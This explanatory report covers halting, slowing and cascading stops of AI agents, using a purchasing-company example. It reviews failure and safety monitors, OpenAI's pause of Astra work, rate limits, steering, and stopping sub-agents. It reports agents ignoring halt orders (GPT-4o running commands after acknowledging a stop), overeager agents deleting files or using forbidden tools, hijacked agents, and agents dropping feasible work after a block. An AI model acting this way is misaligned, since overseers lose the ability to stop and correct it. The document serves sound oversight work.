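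StopLoss cut the cost per solved task on Pro by 24.2%, but it also reduced the number of solved tasks from 144 to 104. Cost per solved task is a suitable measure for an operator with an endless supply of similar tasks, but not for one who needs a particular task done.

AgentStop, a monitor by Pham and colleagues, uses information the model already produces, such as the probability it assigned to each word it chose and how much each step repeated the one before. In tests on web questions and coding problems, it cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% and stopped fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. With a smaller model, it did no better than chance. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the model's internal activity as early as the first round. Their method lets the operator choose what share of successful runs to preserve,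 but it needs access to that internal activity, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

A simpler approach is to have the model estimate whether it can still finish within its budget. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that stopping runs when the model predicted failure saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but abandoned the most runs that would have succeeded.

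These scores may overstate how well a monitor can judge an individual run. As *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out, researchers commonly pool runs of different tasks when they score a predictor. Agents fail at some tasks far more often than others, so a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks. If the task is too hard for the agent, restarting the same agent will probably not help, and the operator may need to hand the task to a stronger model or a person.

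### Forecasting unsafe runs

To prevent harm, a monitor has to decide whether and when to interrupt a run. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 agent runs for testing monitors, marks the first visible warning sign in each run and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A useful alarm comes between the two. In one example, an agent learns that certain files are tagged "critical" and later issues a command to delete them in bulk without confirmation.

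*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to forecast violations that build up over several harmless-looking steps, such as reading customer records and then sending an email. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert these facts into a risk level, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and counted how often it moved from one level to another. The monitor uses those counts to calculate the chance of a violation within a given number of steps.

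On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%.

The type of task may explain most of that result. All 100 runs of communication tasks and 80 of the 100 runs of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs of technical tasks. If the test set had the same proportions, as the sampling method implies, flagging every communication and data-handling task would have caught about 36 of the 38 violations and raised about 4 false alarms on the 34 safe runs, the same score as the monitor's. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are coarse. An agent that read sensitive data and then sent an email could count as a violator even if it removed the sensitive parts.

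More than half of the test runs contained a violation, so 90% of the monitor's alarms were genuine. If only 1% of a company's runs contained a violation, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 7.5% of alarms were genuine. With £20,000 at stake, the expected loss after an alarm would be about £1,500, which would still justify a stop that cost £1,000. If only 0.1% of runs contained a violation, about 0.8% of alarms would be genuine, and the expected loss of about £160 would not justify the stop.

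*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, formerly called Pro2Guard, that learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to move between situations, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen" and "stove on, agent elsewhere". The monitor estimates the chance that the current run will stay safe and intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold. The table illustrates the downside of caution with results for a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor was trained on 30 recorded runs per task.

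| Response to an alarm | Minimum chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but cut the number of completed tasks by about five-sixths. Warning the model instead preserved most of the completed tasks, but a warning works only if the model changes course, and Munirathinam's trials of stop messages show that models often do not.

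Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car. At the 30% setting, it warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. However, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful. At 70%, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

Both monitors rely on a model of risk built for particular kinds of task. General-purpose language models seem less suited to monitoring. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested them on 1,000 sequences in which harmless-looking early steps prepare for openly unethical acts, and found that they struggled to detect the risk early.

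### OpenAI's pause of Astra work

A capability trigger applies to a model rather than to a single run, because if a model may have a dangerous skill, every agent that uses the model may have that skill too.

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of the following:

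- find previously unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had placed its earlier models no higher than the "High" level. It acted without waiting for proof that Astra met either condition, because Astra had done well enough on preliminary tests to leave the question open. This criterion puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it still requires some positive evidence, since a company with poor tests could never rule anything out.

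OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Astra's release would also take longer. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company needed "a little longer to do this safely".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that Astra work had to meet the company's strictest security standard and that the safeguards depended on what the work involved.

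| Type of work | What it needed before it could run |
|---|---|
| Running code written by the model, or other untrusted code | A stronger sandbox, which also had to cover software that the model's output might compromise |
| Higher-risk or untrusted work | Isolation from the internet that would hold even if an attacker broke into one workload or supporting service |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Monitoring for unauthorised or destructive actions |

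OpenAI did not publish a list of the paused workloads. On 18 August it said some Astra training and evaluations met the standard, but a "significant number" of workloads remained paused until engineers had moved them to the new environments. Engineers moved safety and alignment work first. The company's two-week pause in training its latest models was a separate measure.

Under OpenAI's monitoring system, doubt is a reason to pause an activity, as it was in the original decision. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI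 estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

Half an hour would be too long for some agents. The payments agent would send another £72,000 in that time, so the purchasing company should pause it first and investigate afterwards.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By its own assessment, then, OpenAI's suspicion was correct. One case does not show how often such suspicions will be correct, and nobody can tell whether the pause prevented an attack. The pause was also expensive. OpenAI says that meeting its new research security standards brought "great cost and delays".

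OpenAI published no estimate of the probability or size of the harm, so the expected-loss rule cannot show whether the pause was worthwhile. The rule still suggests why the company might act on incomplete evidence, because the possible loss was large and a selective pause let some work continue and the rest restart once it had the right safeguards.

### Wasted work and ignored alarms

Early stops can waste good work, as the losses from StopLoss and ProbGuard show. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were raised on safe runs. The monitors often gave true and false alarms similar risk scores, so a stricter cut-off would not separate them cleanly. Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to ignore the monitor.

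In the example where 0.1% of runs go wrong, staff would check about 55 false alarms for every real one. Someone who has dismissed the first 50 may not look closely at the next, though none of these studies measured how operators respond to repeated false alarms.

Cheaper stops reduce the cost of each false alarm, but not the number of false alarms. Suppose the purchasing company can pause a run, have someone check it and resume it for £50. The break-even risk falls from 5% to 0.25%, so an alarm that indicates a 1.8% risk justifies a pause. Over 10,000 runs, the company would spend about £25,000 on pauses and could avoid losses of up to £180,000. If tired reviewers wrongly cleared half of the real alarms, it could still avoid £90,000. At £1,000 per stop, acting on the same alarms would cost about £509,000.

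That is a good answer when a pause does little harm and can be reversed. It is weaker for agents built on frameworks with the faults that Khan found, where a payment can go out during the pause or be made twice when the agent resumes. A long delay can also bring late fees or make the company miss a supplier's offer.

A false alarm is more disruptive when an agent is working unattended, because no one is available to check it. OpenAI warns that its monitors for Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

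Operators may be able to recover some of the work from a run they stopped by mistake. Pham and colleagues suggest restarting from a checkpoint with different instructions or passing the partial work to another model, but they did not test either method.

### Conditions that favour an early stop

Stopping an agent before harm occurs works best when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, and the agent can save its state and continue without repeating an action. The warning has to come while most of the harm can still be avoided. If the trigger is a forecast, the operator also needs to know roughly how often runs go wrong, and someone has to be available to check alarms quickly.

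The payments agent meets most of these conditions. Money is hard to recover once sent, invoices can usually wait a few minutes, and a person can check the queue against the company's orders. The company should pause the agent for planned maintenance, give it a firm spending limit, and act on fairly weak warnings if pausing would cause little disruption.

The quotes agent is less suited to forecasting. A bad run wastes some computing power and may send a supplier an unnecessary request, so a limit on steps and retries is probably enough.

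## Slowing agents down instead of halting them

Even a short pause stops an agent's good work along with its bad. If a few invoices look odd but most look normal, the purchasing company may prefer to slow the payments agent gradually, letting it keep working under tighter limits.

A slowdown is especially useful when people or other systems rely on the agent. Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, describes a customer-support agent that starts approving incorrect refunds after someone changes its prompt. Taking the agent offline would stop the refunds, but it would also stop the agent from answering questions and filing tickets. If the operator disables only the refund tool, the agent can keep doing both.

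### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Software often enforces one with the token-bucket algorithm, in which a "token" is a permit for one action, not a piece of text.

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. The limiter adds *r* tokens a minute and discards any that would take the total above *b*.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the action waits for the next token, or the limiter refuses it.

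With a bucket of *b* tokens and a refill rate of *r* tokens a minute, the agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions in any *t* minutes. With a bucket of 5 tokens and a refill rate of 1 a minute, the payments agent can make at most 35 payments in half an hour. A larger bucket lets an agent catch up after a quiet spell, but it also allows a larger burst. If the company cuts the refill rate to 1 a minute but leaves 20 tokens in the bucket, the agent can pay out another £8,000 at full speed before the new limit has any effect.

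If every payment uses one token, a £40 invoice counts the same as a £40,000 invoice. The company can instead require one token per pound paid. If the bucket holds up to 2,000 tokens and gains 400 a minute, the agent can pay out at most £14,000 in half an hour. The bucket can never hold enough tokens for an invoice above £2,000, so the harness should send such invoices to a person.

The limiter has to sit between the agent and the bank, and all copies of the agent have to share one limit. If five worker threads each have their own limit of 1 payment a minute, the agent can make 5 payments a minute.

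### How much a slower agent can lose

A simple formula estimates how much a faulty agent will cost before anyone notices:

expected loss = action rate × share wrong × loss per error × time to detection

Suppose 2% of the payments agent's £400 payments are wrong, the company recovers none of that money, and someone notices the problem after 30 minutes. Invoices keep arriving at 6 a minute.

| | 6 payments a minute | 1 payment a minute | Halted |
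|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made in 30 minutes | 180 | 30 | 0 |
| Expected number of wrong payments | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected loss | £1,440 | £240 | £0 |
| Payments left waiting | 0 | 150 | 180 |

These losses are averages, so an unlucky half hour could cost more. The formula also assumes that a slower agent does not take longer to catch, which is true if the company checks its accounts every half hour but not if it notices errors only when suppliers complain. If it takes three wrong payments to prompt an investigation, the company will lose about £1,200 at either speed. The third error comes after about 25 minutes at 6 payments a minute, and after about two and a half hours at 1 a minute. A rate limit therefore needs scheduled checks, or a person who uses the extra time to look at individual payments.

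A slowdown can also be a poor compromise between running and halting. Each payment in the example carries an expected loss of £8, so the company should hold a payment if delaying it costs less than that and send it if the delay costs more. If all the payments are alike, the company should therefore either run the agent at full speed or halt it. The slower rate makes sense when some invoices are more urgent than others, because the agent can pay the 30 most urgent ones first. It can also be worthwhile if watching the agent work helps staff find the fault.

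### A ladder of restrictions

Operators can restrict much more than an agent's speed. The table lists eight steps, from a rate limit to a halt, roughly in order of how restrictive they are.

| Step | What changes | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The agent takes fewer actions a minute | Everything it could do before, including its largest payment |
| Fewer parallel runs | Fewer copies or threads work at once | Everything, at full speed within each remaining run |
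| Fallback model | A weaker or earlier model replaces the current one | Everything its tools allow, perhaps with more mistakes |
| Withdrawal of one tool | The agent loses one kind of action | Everything else, which may include another route to the same result |
| Approval for every action | A person decides on each action | Whatever the reviewer lets through |
| Read-only access | The agent can look at records but not change them | Read data, and pass it on through any channel still open |
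| Draining | The agent accepts no new work | Finish what it has started |
| Halt | The agent stops | Nothing, apart from in-flight actions |

Companies mostly set up fallback models to cope with outages. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a chain of substitutes for each capability. If a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent tool, then offers a reduced service, then hands the task to a person. If a model is unavailable, the software switches to another, often a smaller one. AWS warns against doing this silently, because users then receive worse answers without knowing why.

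Switching a misbehaving agent to a fallback model helps if the current model is at fault. A weaker model is a bad fix for ordinary errors, such as misread invoices, because it may well make more of them. If a new prompt caused the trouble, Arthur recommends restoring the last version that worked, which can take only seconds.

An operator can withdraw a tool before the agent chooses an action or refuse the action afterwards. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes an ordinary guardrail as Filter(π(*s*, *A*)), where *s* is the current situation, *A* is the set of available actions and π is the agent's choice. The agent chooses from all available actions, and a refusal interrupts its work. SafeMCP instead computes π(*s*, Filter(*A*)), which removes tools that would inevitably lead to an unsafe state and lets the agent choose among the rest. An agent that cannot see the payment tool can plan around its absence,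 but the company should still suspend the bank credential in case the agent finds another way to call the bank.

Other software may be waiting for the missing tool's results. Arthur advises returning a clear "temporarily unavailable" message, since a call that hangs can bring down the program that made it.

Requiring approval for every action keeps all the agent's functions but limits it to the reviewer's speed. At 6 payments a minute, a reviewer has 10 seconds for each one, so in practice the company would have to lower the rate as well. With read-only access, nobody has to approve each action, and the payments agent could still match invoices to orders and prepare a list of payments for staff to make.

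In draining, the harness stops taking invoices from the queue and the agent finishes those it already has. This suits planned maintenance because it leaves no task half done, though it could take hours if the agent's tasks last that long. Draining is unsuitable when the company suspects fraud, because the agent keeps its permissions until it finishes its last task.

### Deployment corrections

Graded restriction began as advice to model developers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) drew on incident response in cybersecurity to list what a developer could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. It grouped the measures into five types: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people use it for, and shutdown. The measures include caps on the number of calls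 a model can make to outside software, limits on tools, and "autonomy limits" that let a model answer questions but not carry out tasks.

One of their hypothetical cases illustrates how a rate limit can make some agents impractical to use. A developer raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. Experimental agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour become practical, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The developer restores the old limit but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It keeps the limit for several months while it identifies the culprits and adds other safeguards.

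O'Brien and colleagues argue that a developer is more likely to act if it has options short of shutdown. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive them to competitors, and the damage grows as more organisations depend on the model. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many others had built on them. Options short of shutdown work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can run a copy without the developer's restrictions.

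*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the proposal, describing a spectrum of measures that developers can combine, and called for thresholds and continuous logging to support them. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in August 2026, pausing only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. However, this restricted internal work with an unreleased model, not customers who already depended on a model.

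Organisations that deploy agents can now buy similar controls. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, a product from Straiker lets a customer suspend one agent, revoke its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline. JetStream Security lets customers disable individual agents without disrupting others. TechRadar reports no tests of these products.

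### Moving down, moving up and halting at once

The company can use the loss formula to decide when to move down the ladder. It first sets the expected loss it will accept before the next check, for instance £500. If 2% of payments are wrong and checks happen every 30 minutes, the agent can make 2 payments a minute, for an expected loss of £480. If the error rate rises to 10%, even 1 payment a minute means an expected loss of £1,200, so the company needs a stronger measure.

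Arthur advises choosing the least disruptive measure that will contain the harm, which may mean skipping steps. If all the wrong payments go to one supplier, the company can block payments to that supplier without slowing the others. If a bad prompt makes every refund wrong, slowing the agent only spreads the same errors over a longer period, so the operator should restore the old prompt or disable the tool.

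Loosening an agent's limits should take more evidence than tightening them, or the agent will keep switching between two settings. The company might tighten the limits when more than 2% of checked payments are wrong, and loosen them only after someone has found the cause and the share has stayed below 1%. Restoring one permission at a time makes it easier to see which one brings the problem back. Tsipursky's opinion article about network operators, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a similar rule, in which successful tests justify carefully expanding what an agent can do and a failed test requires a repair first.

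A slowdown also needs a deadline. At 1 payment a minute, the queue grows by 300 invoices an hour. If nobody is investigating, the company is only postponing a decision.

Some signs justify an immediate halt from any step:

- An outsider appears to control the agent.
- One action that the agent can still take would cost more than the company is willing to lose.
- The agent continues to exceed its new limits, which means that they are not working.
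- Staff cannot tell which of the agent's actions are wrong.

Software can apply these rules automatically, or a person can decide. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures spread quickly, and manual ones where monitoring may miss a problem or the decision needs careful thought. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests sending agents' calls through a gateway that checks for spikes in call rates or unusually large requests for data. Either sign could trigger a rate limit within seconds. A person could decide afterwards whether to lift it, because an unnecessary slowdown usually does less harm than a few more minutes of unchecked errors.

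Few organisations seem to work this way. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When an agent exceeds its role, 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks the action, 38% said it holds the action until someone approves it, and 24% said it records the action without intervening.

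### Steering and blocking

The ladder restricts an agent's work as a whole. A finer method is to check each action and block only the unsafe ones. Vendors call this steering when the checker also sends the agent the reason for the block or a safe alternative.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, shows the usual sequence. A guard model reads the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the guard does not allow the action, nothing on the computer changes, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may publish a summary report but not personal details. When the agent tries to publish an unedited draft, the feedback points out the personal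 details and recommends removing them first.

The security company Check Point ran experiments comparing steering, which offers an agent a safe alternative, with plain blocking. The Finnish outlet ETN reports that steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and that steered agents finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no protection. ETN gives no figures and describes the work as a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Check Point has an interest in the result because it promotes steering as the alternative to shutting agents down.

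*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that make unsafe tool calls even when instructed to behave safely. The system records an agent's activity in database tables, tracks where each piece of data goes and checks those movements against written policies. When an action would break a policy, the system gives the agent feedback specific to that case. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents given a full explanation were both safer and more useful than agents given only a safety rating.

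The effect of refusing an action depends largely on what the agent does next. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a defence called AttriGuard on agents facing conflicting instructions. AttriGuard cut the number of runs that ended in a particular unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. After it blocked an unauthorised action, the agent completed an authorised equivalent in 12 of 13 runs. But AttriGuard also blocked nine legitimate actions, and the agent did not complete the authorised task in any of those nine runs. An intervention could also change whether the agent's next sensitive action received the usual check.

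Agents may also give up on work they could have done safely. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned rules to a coding agent and ran it 300 times. In 55 runs, or 18%, an intervention left some harmless and feasible work unfinished.

Checking each action does not make the whole run safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a checker on agents equipped with "skills", which are ready-made instructions for particular tasks. The checker reduced unsafe behaviour, but on one benchmark the agents still scored 44.0% for unsafe actions and 28.7% for completing the harmful task. Counting only completed harmful tasks would therefore understate the unsafe behaviour.

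Steering therefore needs a stopping point. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which an agent has a fixed number of attempts to correct a refused action. If every attempt fails, the guardrail blocks the action permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the exchange.

### Hijacked agents and tired reviewers

The main objection to slowing an agent is that an attacker may need only one action. The loss formula is based on accidental errors that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker who controls the payments agent can choose the most harmful payment it can make. A single £50,000 transfer costs as much as 125 ordinary errors but uses only one token from a bucket that counts payments. Read-only access doesn't stop an attacker who wants information if the agent can still send web requests. For example, an agent that can read supplier prices could send them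 to the attacker in a request.

Check Point accepts this objection. ETN reports that the company recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because a person cannot react in time. It reserves steering for agents that pursue a legitimate task too single-mindedly, for example by deleting files or using a forbidden tool when they meet an obstacle. Check Point considers this problem much more common than hijacking, though ETN gives no figures.

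An operator may not know at first whether an agent is overeager or hijacked. One useful clue is whether the agent's actions still serve its task. An overeager payments agent might skip a required check to pay an invoice sooner, whereas a hijacked one might pay an account that isn't on any invoice. OSGuard's separate label for unrelated actions could help operators tell the two apart, but an attacker can disguise a theft as ordinary work by submitting a false invoice.

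Fixed limits reduce the damage in both cases. If the bank accepts payments only to approved suppliers and only up to £2,000, an attacker cannot send £50,000 to a new account, even with full control of the agent. The company can then risk slowing the agent while it investigates, because it knows the most damage a single payment can do.

Requiring approval for every action can be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it relies on the reviewer's attention. At 1 payment a minute, a reviewer makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour day. If 2% of the payments are wrong, the reviewer should refuse about 10. A reviewer who is used to approving everything and misses half of those will let through about £2,000. ETN reports Check Point's warning that users may look for ways around controls that interrupt work too readily. Several agent frameworks also let actions through while an approval is pending.

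Human approval is better reserved for the few payments where a mistake would be serious, such as those to a new supplier or to changed bank details, with fixed rules handling the rest. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that defences which enforce fixed policies reduce the need for human oversight. They say comparisons with defences based on probabilities miss this benefit, though agents do complete fewer tasks and use more computing power under fixed policies.

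Slowing an agent down is better than halting it when each possible error is small and the company can limit the worst one, when someone will check the work by a known time, and when a halt would disrupt people or systems that depend on the agent. The payments agent meets these conditions once it has a payment cap and a list of approved suppliers. The contracts agent does not, because a single bad agreement could bind the company for years, however slowly the agent files them. The company should withdraw that agent's filing tool at the first sign of trouble and let it keep drafting.

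## Carrying a stop through dependent agents

If the purchasing company stops its coordinator, the three sub-agents can keep working and the supplier's agent can keep submitting invoices. For a cascading stop, the company has to know which agents depend on the coordinator, reach them quickly, and avoid stopping the ones it still needs.

### Three kinds of dependence

Agents can depend on each other in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

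| Dependence | Example | Usual response to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One agent started the other | The coordinator started the payments agent | Stop the sub-agent too, unless someone has decided that it can finish alone |
| One agent calls the other | The supplier's agent asks the coordinator about orders | Leave the caller running and refuse its calls clearly |
| Both use the same credential, queue or memory | The contracts and payments agents read the same list of approved suppliers | Check the shared item, and stop the other agents if it is compromised |

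A stop that followed all these links would reach every agent in the purchasing system. But ignoring shared items is also dangerous. If an attacker has added a false supplier to the approved list, stopping the payments agent will not prevent the contracts agent from signing an agreement with that supplier.

These links are hard to work out during an emergency, so the company needs a register of its agents. Each entry should give the agent's identity, where it runs, which agent started it, which agents it calls, and which credentials, queues and memory it uses. It should also name the person responsible and state what happens to the agent when its parent stops. The software that launches sub-agents should add the entries automatically, because staff will not always know a new agent exists.

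The register works best if every agent has its own identity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this in August 2026. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) points out that an operator can then tell which agent did something odd and switch off only that one. If three sub-agents log in to the bank with one credential, the bank's records will not show which of them made a payment, and revoking the credential will stop all three.

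### The steps of a cascading stop

1. **Block new starts.** Switch off schedules, automatic restarts and any service that launches agents, so that the group cannot grow.
2. **Find the dependents.** Follow the register from the stopped agent to its sub-agents, then to their sub-agents, and so on. List callers and shared items separately.
3. **Choose an order.** Decide which agents to stop first.
4. **Send the stop.** Send it directly to each harness on the list, so that it doesn't rely on one agent to tell the next.
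5. **Withdraw credentials.** Block requests for new ones as well.
6. **Confirm that each agent is inactive.** Investigate any that might still be running.
7. **List what was left unfinished.** Record it for whoever restarts the work.

The order in step 3 depends on the reason for the stop. Stopping sub-agents before their parents lets each parent record what its sub-agents had done. A parent might treat a stopped sub-agent as a failed one and start a replacement, but step 1 should prevent that. Agents that call each other in a circle have no natural order, so the company should stop them all at once. If the company suspects fraud, it should stop the payments agent first, wherever that agent sits in the hierarchy.

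In an orderly stop, the company can give the agents a grace period before it revokes their credentials. If an attacker may control one of the agents, the company should revoke credentials first and accept that some clean-up will fail. For example, the payments agent could not release a card reservation without access to the bank. The company could avoid this problem with a narrow credential that allows an agent to release reservations but not to make payments.

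A message from the agent is poor evidence that it has stopped. In Munirathinam's trials, GPT-4o acknowledged orders to halt and then ran more commands. Better evidence is that the process has ended, the old credential no longer works, and the bank has received no new instructions. If the company cannot reach an agent, it should assume that the agent is still running. For the supplier's agent, the company can confirm only that its own systems refuse that agent's calls.

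For the purchasing system, the list in step 7 would include payments the bank had not confirmed, invoices an agent had taken from the queue, and agreements the contracts agent had drafted but not filed. It should also include messages between agents that the recipient had not read. If the payments agent had just reported a suspicious supplier to the coordinator, that warning could be lost when the agents stop.

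### Sub-agents that start during the stop

A cascading stop can miss a sub-agent that starts at the wrong moment. Suppose the payments agent sometimes starts a sub-agent to check a supplier's bank details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The company's software reads the register, which lists the payments agent |
| 12:00:01 | The payments agent starts a sub-agent |
| 12:00:02 | The stop order reaches the payments agent, which exits |
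| 12:00:03 | The sub-agent is still running, and nobody has sent it the order |

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which event happens first. Reading the register again would find this sub-agent, but not one that it started a moment later.

A launch service can keep a stop from missing agents that are launched while the stop is under way. When someone orders a stop, the service sets a "stopped" flag for the whole group before the software reads the register. Before each launch, the service checks the flag and, if the flag isn't set, adds the new agent to the register, all in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Every new agent is therefore either in the register by the time the flag is set or blocked from launching, so the software needs to read the register only once.

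The new agent should also check the flag when it starts, because the stop may come after the service registers the agent but before the agent runs. Every launch also has to go through the service, but an agent that can run code on a server might start another program directly. The company can limit the damage by giving credentials and network access only to agents in the register.

### Designs from older software

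Software engineers had to solve much of this problem before AI agents existed. The table compares four designs as their documentation describes them. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many servers, and Erlang is a programming language Ericsson developed for telephone equipment.

| Design | Setting | What happens to dependents when the parent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Terminate (the default) | Temporal ends child workflows at once, without clean-up |
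| Temporal | Request cancel | Temporal asks child workflows to cancel, and they can clean up |
| Temporal | Abandon | Child workflows continue |
| Kubernetes | Background (the usual default) | Kubernetes deletes the parent at once and the dependents afterwards |
| Kubernetes | Foreground | Kubernetes deletes the dependents first and the parent last |
| Kubernetes | Orphan | Dependents continue |
| Structured concurrency | One fixed rule | The program cancels the child tasks and waits for them all to end |
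| Erlang supervision tree | A time limit for each child | The supervisor stops its children in turn, starting with the newest, and kills any that exceed the limit |

Temporal calls its setting a parent-close policy, and developers choose one for each child workflow. The default would be a poor choice for the payments agent because it could leave a payment unrecorded. "Request cancel" is a cooperative stop, so the company would still have to suspend the bank credential. A child set to "abandon" keeps running, and while it does, the stop does not reach any of the workflows below it.

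With background deletion in Kubernetes, the parent disappears while its dependents may still be running, so an operator who checks only the parent could conclude too early that the stop is complete. With foreground deletion, the parent stays visible until Kubernetes has removed the dependents marked as blocking the deletion, so the parent's disappearance is better evidence of a complete stop.

Structured concurrency is a programming rule that a block of code cannot finish while any task it started is still running. Python's version also prevents new tasks from being added to a group that is shutting down, which avoids the race described above. The rule applies within one program, but agents often run as separate programs. A child task that does not stop when cancelled can keep the parent waiting indefinitely.

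In Erlang, a supervisor is a process that only starts, watches and restarts other processes. If an operator kills one of those processes directly, the supervisor may well restart it. The operator has to stop it through the supervisor instead, much as the purchasing company has to switch off automatic restarts before it kills a harness.

All four designs follow links between parents and children. Erlang also lets a process request notification when another process ends, which is useful for callers. None of them would detect that two agents read the same corrupted list of suppliers.

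### What agent frameworks do with sub-agents

When someone cancels a parent agent, the effect on its sub-agents depends mostly on where they run. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets one agent use another as a tool, and the sub-agent then runs inside the parent's loop. Cancelling the parent can therefore cancel the sub-agent too. The limits that Khan found still apply, so a tool on a worker thread may still finish its action.

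A sub-agent that runs as a separate service needs its own cancel request. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, the caller asks the other agent to cancel a task, and that agent may reply that it cannot. When someone stops a parent workflow that is waiting for a child workflow's result, AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, tries to stop the child too, but does not guarantee that it will succeed. If the parent started the child without waiting for a result, the child keeps running.

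Child agents do not always inherit their parent's limits on time and spending either. AWS tells developers to give each child the parent's remaining time and budget explicitly, and calls this "an orchestration concern, not a platform feature". With Step Functions, the parent passes these limits as parameters. With Strands, AWS's own agent framework, developers can put them in the child's system prompt (its standing instructions). The model may not follow a limit in its prompt, so the harness has to enforce it as well.

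The coordinator also has to handle money differently from time. It can give all three sub-agents the same deadline if it has 10 minutes left, but if it has £20,000 left and tells each of them it can spend the remaining budget, together they can spend £60,000. The coordinator has to either divide the money or have all the agents draw on one shared total.

A framework might not pass a cancel from a parent agent to its sub-agents. Developers can be sure only by stopping a parent in a test environment and checking whether its sub-agents stop too.

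### How long a cascade takes

Passing a stop down from parent to sub-agent takes longer with each level. If each level checks for an order every 20 seconds, the order can take up to 20 seconds per level, or 60 seconds for three levels. The average would be about 30 seconds, but an operator has to plan for the worst case.

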